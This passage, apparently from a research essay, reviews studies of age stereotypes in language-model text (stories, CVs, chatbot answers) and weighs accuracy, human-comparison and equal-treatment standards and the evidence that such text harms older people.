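| Help from another generation (younger / older) | 25% / 41% | 48% / 76% | 19% / 50% |
| Help from a peer (younger / older) | 31% / 8% | 32% / 0% | 26% / 17% |
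| Help from either, by addition (younger / older) | 56% / 49% | 80% / 76% | 45% / 67% |

In Gemini's and GPT-5's stories, older characters got slightly less help than younger ones. Only Llama's stories gave older characters more help overall.

The shortage of peers is more striking because it appears in all three models' stories. In GPT-5's stories, no older character had help from someone of the same age. A 23-year-old in these stories gets help from knowledgeable friends and colleagues, while a 72-year-old gets it from a grandson. This is a difference in roles, because a story in which older people never help each other has little room for a second capable older person. However, the coding covered only help that the main character received, so it doesn't show how often older characters helped others. Some stories about younger adults include older mentors, though "older" may mean only 40.

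Older characters solved the central problem in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but that is only weak evidence that the true rates are equal, because stories from the same prompt tend to resemble each other and the study could easily have missed a real gap of ten points. The average gap also describes none of the models well, since the gap was 31 points in Llama, one point in GPT-5 and zero in Gemini.

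Characters with no age in the prompt solved the problem most often, in 68% of their stories. That is 22 percentage points more than older characters. Sojib and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this gap, but it is probably not due to chance, because it would be about 2.6 standard errors even if the three stories from each prompt gave no more information than one.

In Gemini and GPT-5, though, younger characters had less agency than characters with no given age, by about the same margin as older characters. This suggests that mentioning any age reduces a character's agency in those two models. Perhaps a 23-year-old beginner gets help from a mentor and a 72-year-old from a grandchild, while a 30-year-old has to sort things out alone. Llama was the only model in which older characters had less agency than younger ones.

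### Help that takes over the decision

Sojib and colleagues agree that a person can receive help without losing agency. They object that helpers in the older-adult stories sometimes also made the decision for the older person.

In a GPT-5 story about transport, a grandson helps his grandmother use a transit app by enlarging the text and teaching her touchscreen gestures. He knows more about phones than she does, so the scene fits the usual stereotype about older adults and technology. But she still decides where she goes, and what he teaches her will presumably let her travel without asking him for help.

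A Gemini story about automated systems contains a clear example of benevolent ageism. A daughter decides to renovate the house where her father has long lived and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." Her motive is kind and the line doesn't insult him, but she has decided for him that his home needs changing and how much risk he may take there. Her reason also makes it awkward for him to object, because he would seem to be arguing against his own safety.

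A competence score could easily rank the father above the grandmother, because she can't work her phone and he may be good at everything he tries. That ranking would be wrong, because he loses some control over his life and she doesn't.

The evidence that this happens often is weak. Sojib and colleagues give two further examples of lost control: a refrigerator that says, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection", and a woman who feels like "a guest in her own life". Both of these, like the daughter's renovation, come from stories about automated systems, a subject that easily leads to plots about losing control to machines, whatever the character's age. The researchers also had more chances to find such scenes there, because it is the only subject for which they read all three versions of each model's stories. They write that younger characters more often stayed involved in decisions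 when they received help, but they give no count for either age.

### Praise that depends on a low expectation

Some stories praise older characters in a way that assumes most older people would have failed. The title of the paper by Sojib and colleagues comes from a Llama story about career growth: "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". "Despite" makes sense only if there was some reason to expect the opposite, so the sentence assumes that age usually makes people less eager. "Despite being 30, Margaret was eager to make a change" sounds odd because being 30 gives no such reason.

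Methods that score traits would probably miss the problem. "Eager" is a word for drive, so the sentence would raise Margaret's score for assertiveness, a trait that Hong and Choi found lacking in GPT-4o's older people. A model trained to write about more ambitious older adults could therefore score better while producing many characters like Margaret, who remind readers that ambition is unusual at their age. Sojib and colleagues likewise warn that more older characters, or more positive ones, may not widen the range of lives that the stories show. Nobody seems to have tested this by asking a model for competent older characters and counting how often it treats them as exceptions.

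An alternative is a capable older character whose age doesn't matter to the plot, such as a 70-year-old accountant who uses her professional skill to find missing money. Some of the stories come close. In one, an automated logistics system breaks down, and a character called Arthur uses his practical experience to propose a way around it, saying, "The sensors are down, but the roads aren't." He is competent and in charge, but his competence comes from past experience. A younger character in a similar setting starts exploring automation out of curiosity, after finding tutorials online. This contrast resembles the split between ability and drive in GPT-4o's descriptions.

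Mentioning an expectation about older people is not necessarily ageist, because older workers do face prejudice and a story may mention it to criticise it. A GPT-5 character "learned how to present with confidence without apologizing for her age", which can be read as a complaint about her workplace. The evidence is stronger when the narrator holds the expectation, as in Margaret's story and a Gemini story about learning photography, which refers to "the familiar resistance that comes with age" as if it were a plain fact.

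Chatbots can detect this kind of praise when it is blunt. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues asked six chatbots to rate Spanish sentences, and all six rated "It's incredible that you still work" as discriminatory. Four gave the same rating to "For an older person, she is quite active", and only ChatGPT objected to "You look very good for your age". The chatbots seem less likely to detect the assumption behind a sentence when it sounds more like an ordinary compliment, though three sentences can only suggest this.

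### "Tips" for the young, "assistance" for the old

Chatbots can also assign roles to their own users. Belotti and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Jasper and Perplexity which of their functions would be useful to younger and to older people. They held one long conversation with each chatbot in September 2024, using new accounts and cleared browsers so that earlier searches would not influence the answers.

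ChatGPT offered older people simple explanations, health information and "Communication Assistance". It offered younger people help with learning and creating content, and "Entertainment and Technology Tips". Offering older people assistance rather than tips suggests that they are struggling, while younger people are already managing. Belotti, Fernández-Ardèvol and colleagues (2026) call this benevolent stereotyping in *The Uneven Politics of AI Bias*. The stories follow the same pattern, with older people receiving care while younger people work on projects.

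The two words do not divide neatly by age group, since ChatGPT's list for younger people also includes "assistance with research" and its list for older people includes "wellness tips". The difference in subject matter is more convincing, because health and simplification appear for older people and creativity for younger people. That difference varied by chatbot, however. Gemini suggested "Learning new things" to older users, and Jasper recommended research and content creation to both groups.

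The question also asked for a generalisation about each age group, so some difference was almost bound to appear. With a single conversation per chatbot, we can't tell how stable the answers are. The interviews illustrate how a chatbot can cast an older user as someone who needs help, but they don't show how often this happens when an older person asks for something specific.

### Is the older adult the character or the reader?

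Sojib and colleagues acknowledge that "a story for an older adult" is ambiguous. It could mean a story about an older person or one for an older person to read. The models clearly applied the phrase to the main character, since the median age was 72, but they may also have been writing for an older reader. A story about online banking for an older reader sounds like teaching material, which usually has a beginner and someone who explains things, and the grandson with the transit app would fit that pattern.

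If so, some of the scenes of help may reflect assumptions about what older readers need to learn rather than about what older characters are like. That could still be patronising, but it would be a different finding, closer to that of Islam's study of messages addressed to seniors.

A small change in wording would remove the ambiguity. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 650,000 stories from 23 models in 10 languages. Its prompt contains the words "The main character is", followed by a description, so it cannot refer to the reader. In 21 of the 23 models, retired characters were still linked with disability, at about 2.7 times the rate that chance would predict. However, a disabled character can make every decision in a story, and Le Jeune and colleagues did not record who made the decisions.

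### Can another model code the stories?

The figures on help and problem-solving depend on Claude's reading of the stories. Sojib and colleagues did not tell it which model had written a story or which age the prompt had requested, but details such as grandchildren can still reveal the main character's approximate age. If Claude has learned the same stereotype, it may count a grandson's advice to a 72-year-old as substantial help and a flatmate's identical advice to a 23-year-old as conversation.

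Sojib and colleagues list validation by human annotators as future work. It may be needed because people and models can judge text differently. When Le Jeune and colleagues asked both to rate how harmful various associations were, their ratings correlated at only 0.64. Agreement on who solved a problem in the stories would probably be higher, since that question is less subjective than harm, but nobody has measured it.

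The age-swapping check for scoring models would also work on Claude. If the 72-year-old is changed to a 32-year-old and the grandson to a flatmate, Claude's answers about who helped and who solved the problem should stay the same.

### What a count of decisions would look like

The claim that older characters lose control of decisions needs a count, and the unit should be the decision, since one story may contain several. Coders would mark each point at which someone settles a matter in the main character's life, such as where to live, how to spend money or whether to take a job. For each decision they would record:

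- who made it: the main character, someone else, or both together;
- whether anyone consulted the main character first;
- whether the main character objected, and whether the objection changed anything.

The most useful figure would be the share of decisions that someone else made without the main character's agreement. The grandson's lesson would not count toward it, but the daughter's renovation would, unless her father had agreed to it earlier in the story. Researchers would then compare the figure for older and younger characters in stories on the same subject, so that plots in which a refrigerator overrides its owner's choices did not distort the result.

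Such a study would need more stories. Suppose someone overrules the main character in 10% of stories about older adults and 5% of stories about younger ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 430 stories for each age group, more than twice as many as Sojib and colleagues had. Stories from the same prompt are similar to each other, so the researcher would need even more than that.

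Another approach uses Shieh and colleagues' ratio and leaves age out of the prompt. A researcher could ask for stories in which one person makes an important decision for a relative, then record both characters' ages. If people over 60 made up 40% of the relatives and 8% of the decision-makers, the ratio would be 5. This would show which roles the models give older characters by default.

Counting verbs would take less work but be less informative. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues listed the verbs that had "older person" as their subject in the chatbots' Spanish texts. They found mostly verbs such as "have" and "maintain", which they interpret as a sign of passivity. But ChatGPT's list also includes "opt", and YouChat's includes "choose". Such a list can show that an older person chose something, but not whether anyone respected the choice. It also leaves out the daughter's renovation, because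 she is the subject of that sentence.

Part of the comparison may not require new stories, because Sojib and colleagues also told Claude to rate every main character's warmth and competence from 1 to 7. The paper does not analyse those ratings. If older characters were rated as competent as younger ones but were overruled more often in the stories, that would be direct evidence that trait scores miss part of the stereotype.

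## Whether the text is a stereotype or a fair description

A difference between ages in a model's text is not yet a bias. GPT-4o uses fewer words for drive when it describes 80-year-olds than when it describes 30-year-olds, but most 80-year-olds have retired, and few people would expect them to be planning a career. To call the text unfair, we need something to compare it with. People who argue about it tend to use one of three standards, often without stating which. Each can be applied to the sentence in which GPT-4o wrote that an older person's priorities might shift from possessions and career towards relationships and experiences:

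| Standard | The text is fair if | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | Older people really are as it describes them | Fair, because it matches research on goals in later life |
| Human writing | It is no worse than what people write about older adults | Probably kinder than usual, because printed English leans slightly negative about old age |
| Equal treatment | Changing only the age in the prompt would not change the description | Biased, if GPT-4o writes such sentences more often about older people |

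Three people could therefore call the sentence accurate, kind and biased without disagreeing about anything GPT-4o wrote.

### What changes with age

Personality changes over a lifetime. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* (2006), a meta-analysis by Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, combined 92 samples from studies that followed people over time. On average, people gained in social dominance (close to assertiveness), conscientiousness and emotional stability, mostly between 20 and 40. Social vitality (closer to sociability) and openness rose in adolescence and fell in old age. Agreeableness changed only in old age. Roberts and Mroczek (2008), in *Personality trait change in adulthood*, add that people become warmer and more self-confident with age, again mostly between 20 and 40.

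These findings fit some of the generated text quite well. GPT-4o's warmth scores peak at 40 and then dip slightly, close to the timing in Roberts and Mroczek's review. DeepSeek describes older people with words such as "quiet", which fits the fall in social vitality.

GPT-4o's descriptions match real personality changes less well for assertiveness. People gain social dominance between 20 and 40, but positive assertiveness words become slightly rarer in the descriptions across those ages. The share of such words is not a trait score, but we would expect it to rise if the descriptions reflected real personalities. The meta-analysis also does not report a decline in dominance in old age.

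Replication Index (2019), a blog about the credibility of psychological research, criticizes the 2006 meta-analysis of personality change, comparing it to a bundle of risky loans that investors mistake for a safe investment. *Patterns of mean-level change in personality traits across the life course* found greater change in studies of younger cohorts, so a description that was accurate for one generation of 75-year-olds may not fit the next.

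According to the psychologist Laura Carstensen's theory of socioemotional selectivity, people who feel they have plenty of time invest in knowledge, new contacts and careers, while people who feel that time is short prefer close relationships and experiences that matter to them now. Age changes these goals mainly because it shortens the time ahead, and younger people who face an ending tend to show similar preferences. GPT-4o's sentence is almost a paraphrase of this theory, which supports the sentence but not the label "low competence".

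Mental abilities change in both directions. Fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, declines on average from early adulthood, and people in their seventies commonly score a standard deviation or more below people in their twenties. Vocabulary holds up much better, and older adults often outscore younger ones. (Both comparisons mix the effects of ageing with differences between generations, such as years of schooling.)

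A single ability score doesn't separate fluid reasoning from knowledge. GPT-4o uses positive ability words slightly more often for people aged 80 than for people aged 30, which is too favorable if the words refer to fluid reasoning but reasonable if they refer to knowledge.

### What an average says about one person

Even an accurate average says little about an individual when two groups overlap. Suppose a trait has the same bell-shaped spread among older and younger people, but the older average is d standard deviations lower. If we pick one person from each group at random, the chance that the older one scores higher is

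P = Φ(−d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because the difference between two random people varies more than either person's score does. For d = 0.3, P is Φ(−0.21), or about 42%. Other gaps give these results:

| Gap between the averages (d) | Chance that the older person scores higher | Variation that age group explains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 0.2% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 2% |
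| 0.5 | 36% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 24% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 36% |

The last column assumes groups of equal size. At a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, a randomly chosen younger person scores higher than a randomly chosen older person 58% of the time, not much better than chance. Even for fluid reasoning, where the gap is one standard deviation, the older person scores higher in about one comparison in four.

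A true average can also mislead because the people we meet are rarely a random sample. A 75-year-old who applies for a job is probably more interested in working than most people that age, since people with no interest seldom apply. An employer who believes that ambition fades with age may doubt the applicant's ambition, even though applying is evidence of it.

Hong and Choi's prompt invites generalisation by giving only an age, and it can be read in two ways. If "a 75-year-old person" means the typical one, the answers should report averages and be much alike. If it means a particular 75-year-old, the answers should vary as much as people do. We could test for that variation by pairing 100 of these descriptions with 100 descriptions of 30-year-olds. If the true gap in ambition is 0.3 standard deviations, the older person should be the more ambitious one in about 42 pairs. A model that always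 describes the typical case would fail this test even if its averages were perfect.

### Exaggeration

A model can get the direction of a difference right and its size wrong. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) tests for this in political groups, using a formula from earlier research on stereotypes. Applied to age, it would be

believed average for older people = (1 + γ) × true average for older people − γ × true average for younger people

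The belief is accurate when γ is 0, and it exaggerates a "kernel of truth" when γ is positive. For example, if ambition on a five-point scale averages 3.0 among older people and 3.3 among younger people, then with γ = 1 the believed average for older people is 2.7, which is twice as far below the younger average as the true figure.

Nobody seems to have estimated γ for a model's beliefs about older adults, but research on other groups gives some reason to expect exaggeration. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with answers that models gave for simulated people. Political views explained about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. Simulated people who shared a political label disagreed with each other much less than real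 people who share one. But these examples concern attitudes and politics, and age may work differently.

We can't assume that a model's portrayal of older adults has some truth in it just because many human stereotypes do. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what others think, led people to exaggerate real differences between groups, whereas the models' interpretations drifted away from those differences.

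Models also make simulated people too pleasant in general. *Agentic Society* (2024) compared real personality scores across ages with scores simulated by GLM-4, a Chinese language model. The simulated people were more agreeable and conscientious than real people and less neurotic, apparently because developers train models to be well-behaved. Such a model would describe older people as warm even if it had no stereotype about age. Warm text about 80-year-olds is therefore informative only when compared with text about other ages.

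### What people write about old age

The longest record of human writing on the subject comes from *Increasing Negativity of Age Stereotypes across 200 Years* (Ng, Allore and colleagues, 2015), which used a 400-million-word collection of American books, magazines and newspapers from 1810 to 2009. For each decade, the researchers found the words that appeared most often within four words of 11 terms such as "elderly", "old people" and "senior citizen". They kept the 13,100 words that referred to an old person and rated them from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative).

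On a scale where 3 is neutral and higher scores are more negative, the average began at 2.93 and rose by 0.012 per decade, becoming negative after about 1880. Ng and colleagues describe this as an 8.2% increase in negativity. The rise is about a quarter of a point in 200 years, which puts the end of the period near 3.17. The trend is steady, but modern American print is only mildly negative about old age on this measure. GPT-4o's generally positive descriptions would probably get a more positive score.

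Negativity rose with the share of words about health and illness, and with the share of the population over 65. Ng and colleagues suspect that the medical view of ageing contributed to the negativity, though these associations can't establish causes. Words about illness also make the ratings harder to interpret, because a word like "sickness" is unpleasant without being contemptuous. The scale runs only from positive to negative, so it can't distinguish pity from hostility or show whether writers portrayed older people as warm but incompetent.

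The result also depends on what writers call older people. *Role-Based Framing of Older Adults Linked to Decreased Ageism Over 210 Years* extended the record to 2019 and compared terms for age, such as "senior citizen", with terms for roles, such as "grandparent". Negativity rose by 15% around the age terms and by 4% around the role terms. When a prompt gives only an age, the model's text is best compared with writing about "senior citizens", which is also the comparison more favorable to the model.

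People's survey answers can also differ from what they write. In a 2024 study by Fraser and colleagues, people rated farmers as unassertive in a survey but described them in writing as "hard-working" and "strong". The study also compared the survey ratings with sentences by crowd-workers and ChatGPT and with social media posts, and agreement varied by dimension. It did not cover older adults, but it suggests that a model could match what people write about a group without matching what they say in a survey. Critics who refer to "the human stereotype" should therefore specify which they mean.

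### Is there a matched comparison?

No study appears to have compared model text about older adults with text that people wrote for the same prompt. Sojib and colleagues, for instance, compared their generated stories only with each other.

The closest comparison is by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to answer open questions as a member of each of 16 groups, such as what it is like to belong to that group in America. One group was Baby Boomers, then aged 59 to 77. They collected 100 answers per question from each model and from real members of each group.

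Nearly every model gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every group. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five options, the two GPT models' answers typically covered only three. This happened for Millennials and Generation Z as well as Baby Boomers, so the lack of variety is not specific to how models treat older people.

The study also compared the models' answers with those of group members and of outsiders imitating them. Text that names a group often comes from outsiders, so a model may learn the outsiders' version. GPT-4 showed this problem with several groups, including Generation Z and people with impaired vision, but Wang and colleagues did not single out Baby Boomers.

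In any future comparison of model and human writing about an 80-year-old, it matters whether the human writers are 80 or 25, because a model's text could resemble one group's far more than the other's. Wang and colleagues' models also wrote in the voice of older people, whereas the dispute is mainly about text that describes older people.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for the lack of variety in models' answers is less convincing than the finding itself. They argue that training rewards models for producing the most likely text. But the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so in principle it preserves rare answers too. Later training to make chatbots agreeable may explain more, as they suggest for the GPT models. It can't be the whole explanation, because a model with much of that training removed also gave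 less varied answers than people.

### Changing only the age

Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test because the test requires neither facts about older people nor human text. However, the rest of the prompt has to stay the same. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 1,050 groups of test prompts that should have differed only by age within each group. In 1,034 of the groups, the wording also differed in other ways, so a model that responded differently to those prompts might have been reacting to the wording. Hong and Choi avoided this problem by changing only the number.

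Treating readers of all ages equally can conflict with how people write. In Islam's messages about energy policy, all three models wrote less formally to young adults than to older readers. Islam acknowledges that people who study language would expect this from human writers too. A human campaign writer would probably do the same, and some older readers may prefer the more formal style.

Taken literally, the standard would require a model to describe a 10-year-old and an 80-year-old identically, which nobody wants. Its supporters have to allow some differences, such as retirement, and forbid others, such as an assumption of incompetence. They will usually need facts about older people to justify which differences they allow.

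### The CVs that favour older men

Official figures exist for the ages of working men and women, so Guilbeault and colleagues could compare media with the facts unusually well. They matched 867 social categories in Google Images to US occupations. In the service and production industries, women were older than men in every year of the official data, but Google's images reversed this difference, showing the men as older.

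In the CVs that ChatGPT wrote, women were 1.6 years younger than men. The CVs fail two of the standards, because they do not match the workforce and changing the name was enough to change the age. But the age gap is not unusual compared with human media, where, for example, female celebrities in photographs on the film site IMDb were 6.5 years younger on average than male ones.

Guilbeault and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini score almost 40,000 of these CVs from 1 to 100. Scores rose with the applicants' ages (r = 0.27), and rose faster for men. They should have fallen if the model simply treated older people as less competent. Older men received the highest scores, and young women scored higher than young men. Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* presents the study as evidence of bias against older women, who scored lower than older men but higher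 than younger women.

Older applicants probably score higher partly because their CVs list more experience, so a high score for a 60-year-old may reflect experience rather than age. Occupation also matters, since senior jobs attract older applicants with more impressive histories. When the researchers held occupation and name constant, each extra year of age added only about 0.04 points, or 1.6 points over 40 years.

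The result is also consistent with the stereotype content model. In that model, perceived competence comes from status, and a CV restores the status that an older man loses in retirement. He resembles the "elder statesman" more than the "perfect grandmother". Neither experience nor status readily explains why an additional year was worth more to a man than to a woman in the same occupation. A stereotype about age alone can't explain that difference either, though one that combines age with gender might.

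### Do models make some groups sound more alike?

A model's text can be accurate on average and still describe everyone in a group as alike. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that when models portray society, the aim should be fair representation, and that sameness is a failure.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested whether this failure affects some groups more than others. They had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. They measured the cosine similarity of every pair of texts from the same prompt. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations more alike, respectively, than texts about White Americans. Texts about women were only 0.04 standard deviations more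 alike than texts about men. Lee and colleagues did not test age, although they cite research showing that people see other age groups as more uniform than their own.

Later tests disagree about how robust the effect is. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoided embeddings by asking GPT-4 for a single word or expression and calculating the chance that two random answers differ:

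PD = 1 − Σp²

where p is the share of answers that gave a particular word. If three words make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the answers, PD is 0.62. Across five studies, the bias changed considerably with small changes to the prompt. The earlier result might therefore have come partly from the embedding models.

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, tested six newer models with 200 different story prompts. In five models, texts about Black people were more alike than texts about White people, and in five, texts about women were more alike than texts about men. The variety of prompts makes it less likely that the effect depends on one wording, but the similarity scores still came from embeddings. Lee and Jeon also measured how uncertain the models were about each next word, and found no differences by gender and few consistent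 ones by race.

Only one later test is relevant to age. In *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, models described pictures while playing people of different ages. For each description, the researchers found the ten most similar descriptions and checked how many came from the same persona. Chance would give 25%. The share was 37% for the older persona, 31% for the young one, 25% for the middle-aged one and 39% when the model had no persona.

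This suggests that the older persona has a recognisable style, largely because it talks about memories. It is weaker evidence of uniformity, because a middle-aged persona may have both younger and older neighbours if its style lies between the other two, and the descriptions with no persona clustered most. It remains unclear whether models describe older adults as more alike than younger ones.

### The best argument for each standard

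One reason to favor accuracy over the other standards is that it lets us reject ageist statements as false. Someone who objects to "old people can't learn" because many of them do is relying on facts, and can't easily dismiss other facts for being less welcome. People also ask models about old age because they want to know about it. A woman planning for retirement is better off learning that reasoning tends to slow and vocabulary tends to last than reading a description that omits both.

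The argument for comparing models with human writers is that generated text usually replaces text a person would have written. If a chatbot writes a retirement speech instead of a colleague, the practical question is whether its speech is more or less condescending than the colleague's would have been. A model could fall well short of the ideal and still improve on what people read now. Without the human comparison, nobody can tell whether using the model makes the portrayal of old age better or worse.

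Equal treatment protects individuals, who cannot control the average for their age. Suppose an ambitious 75-year-old asks a chatbot for career advice and receives suggestions about hobbies. Those suggestions do not help her, even if they suit most people her age and a human adviser might have made them too. The problem is greater when one model answers millions of people, because a small difference between averages can become the starting assumption about every older person who uses it.

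## Whether such text harms older people

Whether a description harms someone may not depend only on whether it is fair. One 75-year-old may laugh when a chatbot wrongly assumes she has lost her ambition, while an accurate remark about slower reasoning may put another off taking a course. Researchers who worry about harm mostly rely on stereotype embodiment theory, which the psychologist Becca Levy set out in 2009.

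### How a stereotype becomes part of the self

Most people who look down on another race will never belong to it, but most people who look down on the old will eventually be old themselves. Levy's theory concerns what happens to them then. Shimizu (2021), in *An Overlooked Perspective in Psychological Interventions to Reduce Anti-elderly Discriminatory Attitudes*, divides it into four processes:

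1. People absorb stereotypes about old age throughout their lives, beginning in childhood.
2. These stereotypes can affect their judgements and actions without their noticing.
3. The stereotypes gain force when people start to see themselves as old.
4. They then affect people by psychological, behavioural and physiological routes.

For example, a girl hears her family joke about her grandfather's memory. When she loses her keys at 30, she blames a busy week, but when she loses them at 70, she blames her age. She may then lose confidence in her memory (the psychological route), give up her bridge club (the behavioural route) and live with more stress, which strains the body (the physiological route).

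There is some evidence for each route. *What do we really know about age-related stereotypes and well-being* (Rasset, Mange and Augustinova, 2024) cites studies in which healthy habits partly explained why people with positive views of their own ageing lived longer. Another study pointed to C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. People with negative views were also more likely to develop depression and anxiety. The biological route has the least evidence, which *Psychosocial and biological pathways to aging* calls "still scarce".

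The theory predicts how beliefs affect people, so we can't use it to determine whether a text contains a stereotype. Researchers have reasonably used it to choose word lists and themes for audits, but finding those words in a text is not evidence that the text hurts anyone.

More often, researchers cite the theory as a reason to worry. Hong and Choi argue that older people who repeatedly read such descriptions may come to doubt their own agency, and that their mental performance may suffer. Sojib and colleagues similarly argue that stories teach older readers how to live in old age. Neither team tested readers, and Hong and Choi acknowledge that such tests are needed. The Universitat Oberta de Catalunya (UOC) was less careful when it announced the interviews with five chatbots. It stated that the chatbots' age biases "affect their users", but the researchers had interviewed only the chatbots.

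### Do people see themselves as they see the old?

Fung and Fung (2023), in *AGE STEREOTYPE INTERNALIZATION ACROSS AGE AND CULTURES*, asked 3,083 people aged 30 to 99 how they saw their own ageing and older adults. For each person, they calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings. Someone who thinks older people do well in family life and badly in health, and who expects the same for herself, would have a high correlation.

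| Society | People | Correlation | Change with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 660 | 0.58 | Rose until 64, then fell |
| Hong Kong | 524 | 0.57 | None |
| Czechia | 617 | 0.47 | Rose steadily |
| Germany | 790 | 0.45 | Fell until 52, rose until 79, then fell |
| United States | 492 | 0.40 | None |

People in all five societies tend to see themselves much as they see older adults. Absorbing a stereotype could explain this, but there are other explanations. People may generalize from themselves, as when a man with a bad hip assumes that most people his age have one. Both sets of ratings may also be accurate, since someone who knows that health usually declines with age will expect their own to decline.

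The age results don't fit the theory well. If stereotypes affect people more as they come to see themselves as old, the correlation should rise in later life, but it rose steadily only in Czechia. One possible explanation is that many people in their seventies don't yet feel old. *Subjective aging and psychological well-being in older adults* (Song, Jia and Hou, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which adults from midlife onwards felt about 20% younger than they were. A 75-year-old who feels 60 may not apply a chatbot's description of 75-year-olds to themselves.

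Song and colleagues also cite a study in which general age stereotypes affected health only through people's views of their own ageing. This finding supports the order of events in Levy's theory, but this kind of analysis has to assume which variable causes which.

### Can a stereotype work without being noticed?

Psychologists have tested the second process by exposing people to words or images and checking whether their behaviour changes, a method called priming. In a 1996 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words that Americans connect with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These students then walked down a corridor more slowly than students who had seen neutral words. Shimizu still cites this experiment as support for the theory.

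Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment in 2012 with 120 students, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, the students walked more slowly when the experimenters expected them to, so the original result may have come from the experimenters' expectations.

This failure counts less against Levy's theory because the students were young and had no reason to apply the stereotype to themselves. Levy's own 1996 experiment is more relevant because it tested older people. She flashed words about age too briefly for them to read consciously, and their memory improved after positive words and worsened after negative ones. Renee Stein and colleagues only partly reproduced this result in 2002.

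A more recent test avoided priming. In *Endorsement and embodiment of cautiousness-related age stereotypes*, Huang and Rothermund (2023) argue that the word "old" alone often fails to bring a particular trait to mind, because people's stereotypes depend on the situation. So they used whole statements, such as that old people are cautious when protecting themselves against the coronavirus. After each statement, participants pressed a key to identify whether the screen showed "True" or "False". People who accept a statement tend to respond faster to "True".

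Huang and Rothermund then checked whether older people who held the stereotype more strongly were themselves more cautious. They estimated caution from how much evidence each person seemed to need before pressing a key. The 125 older adults clearly held the stereotype, but their caution was almost uncorrelated with how strongly they held it. The correlation was 0.03 when the researchers measured belief by reaction times and −0.04 when they asked about it directly.

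The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance so that they could not pick a favourable analysis afterwards. But 125 people were probably too few to detect a correlation much below 0.25. The study was also a demanding test of the theory, since there is no obvious reason why a belief about avoiding infection should make someone slower at pressing keys.

### Tests that make older people nervous

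The evidence is better for stereotype threat, in which people perform worse because they worry about confirming a negative belief about their group. Rasset and colleagues describe a study of two short tests that doctors use to screen for memory problems. Of the older adults who felt highly threatened, 40% scored low enough to meet the criteria for mild cognitive impairment, compared with 10% of those who felt little threat.

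In 2015 Ruth Lamont and colleagues combined 37 studies of older adults and found that stereotype threat lowered performance by 0.28 standard deviations on average. The effect was larger when experimenters hinted at the stereotype (0.52) than when they stated an age difference as a fact (0.09). This suggests that hinting at a stereotype can lower performance more than stating it directly, which is relevant to text as mild as GPT-4o's.

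However, these effects arise during a test and may disappear soon afterwards. A test result that wrongly suggests impairment could still have serious consequences if a doctor acts on it. A chatbot could contribute only if its text reminded someone of the stereotype shortly before the test, which must happen sometimes but probably not often.

### Do people with negative views of ageing die sooner?

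In 2002 Levy and colleagues published a study of 660 people in Ohio who had answered questions about their own ageing when they were 50 or older. The study followed their survival for up to 23 years. Median survival was 7.5 years longer among those with more positive views than among those with less positive ones. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, socioeconomic status, loneliness and health.

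One objection is that poor health makes people gloomy about ageing. One of the five questionnaire items was "I have as much pep as I did last year", and someone with undiagnosed heart disease might truthfully disagree.

Adjusting for health only partly answers this, because surveys measure health imperfectly. Suppose that views of ageing have no effect on survival, and that true health correlates at 0.5 with both. Views and survival will then correlate at 0.25. If the survey's measure correlates at 0.8 with true health, it will correlate at 0.4 with both views and survival, and the correlation that remains after adjustment is

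(0.25 − 0.4 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.09 / 0.84 ≈ 0.11

A researcher would find a small association that survived the adjustment, even though views of ageing did nothing.

Rasset and colleagues cite several meta-analyses in which negative views of ageing predicted poorer health, but the typical association is small. In a 2023 update, Gerben Westerhof and colleagues combined 107 long-term studies and found a likelihood ratio of 1.35, where 1 would mean no association.

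Defenders of the theory can reply that most people who were already seriously ill would have died early in a 23-year study, so illness at the start can't easily explain differences many years later. They can also argue that negative views plausibly affect health through behaviour, since someone who thinks decline is inevitable has less reason to exercise. Poor health probably makes people gloomy, and gloom probably makes their health somewhat worse. If so, negative views do some harm, but the 7.5-year figure probably overstates it.

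### Most of the generated text is positive

Even if Levy's theory is right about people, GPT-4o's descriptions may not hurt them. *Internalization of negative societal views on old age into self-perceptions of aging* explains that, in her theory, positive stereotypes can benefit those who absorb them. An older reader who absorbed GPT-4o's mostly positive descriptions might therefore come to view ageing more favourably.

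A study cited by Song and colleagues also supports this conclusion. People who saw gains in their own ageing were less likely to die over 23 years, while seeing losses made no difference. If that is right, cheerful text about wisdom might do some good, and an occasional remark about caution or stubbornness might do little harm.

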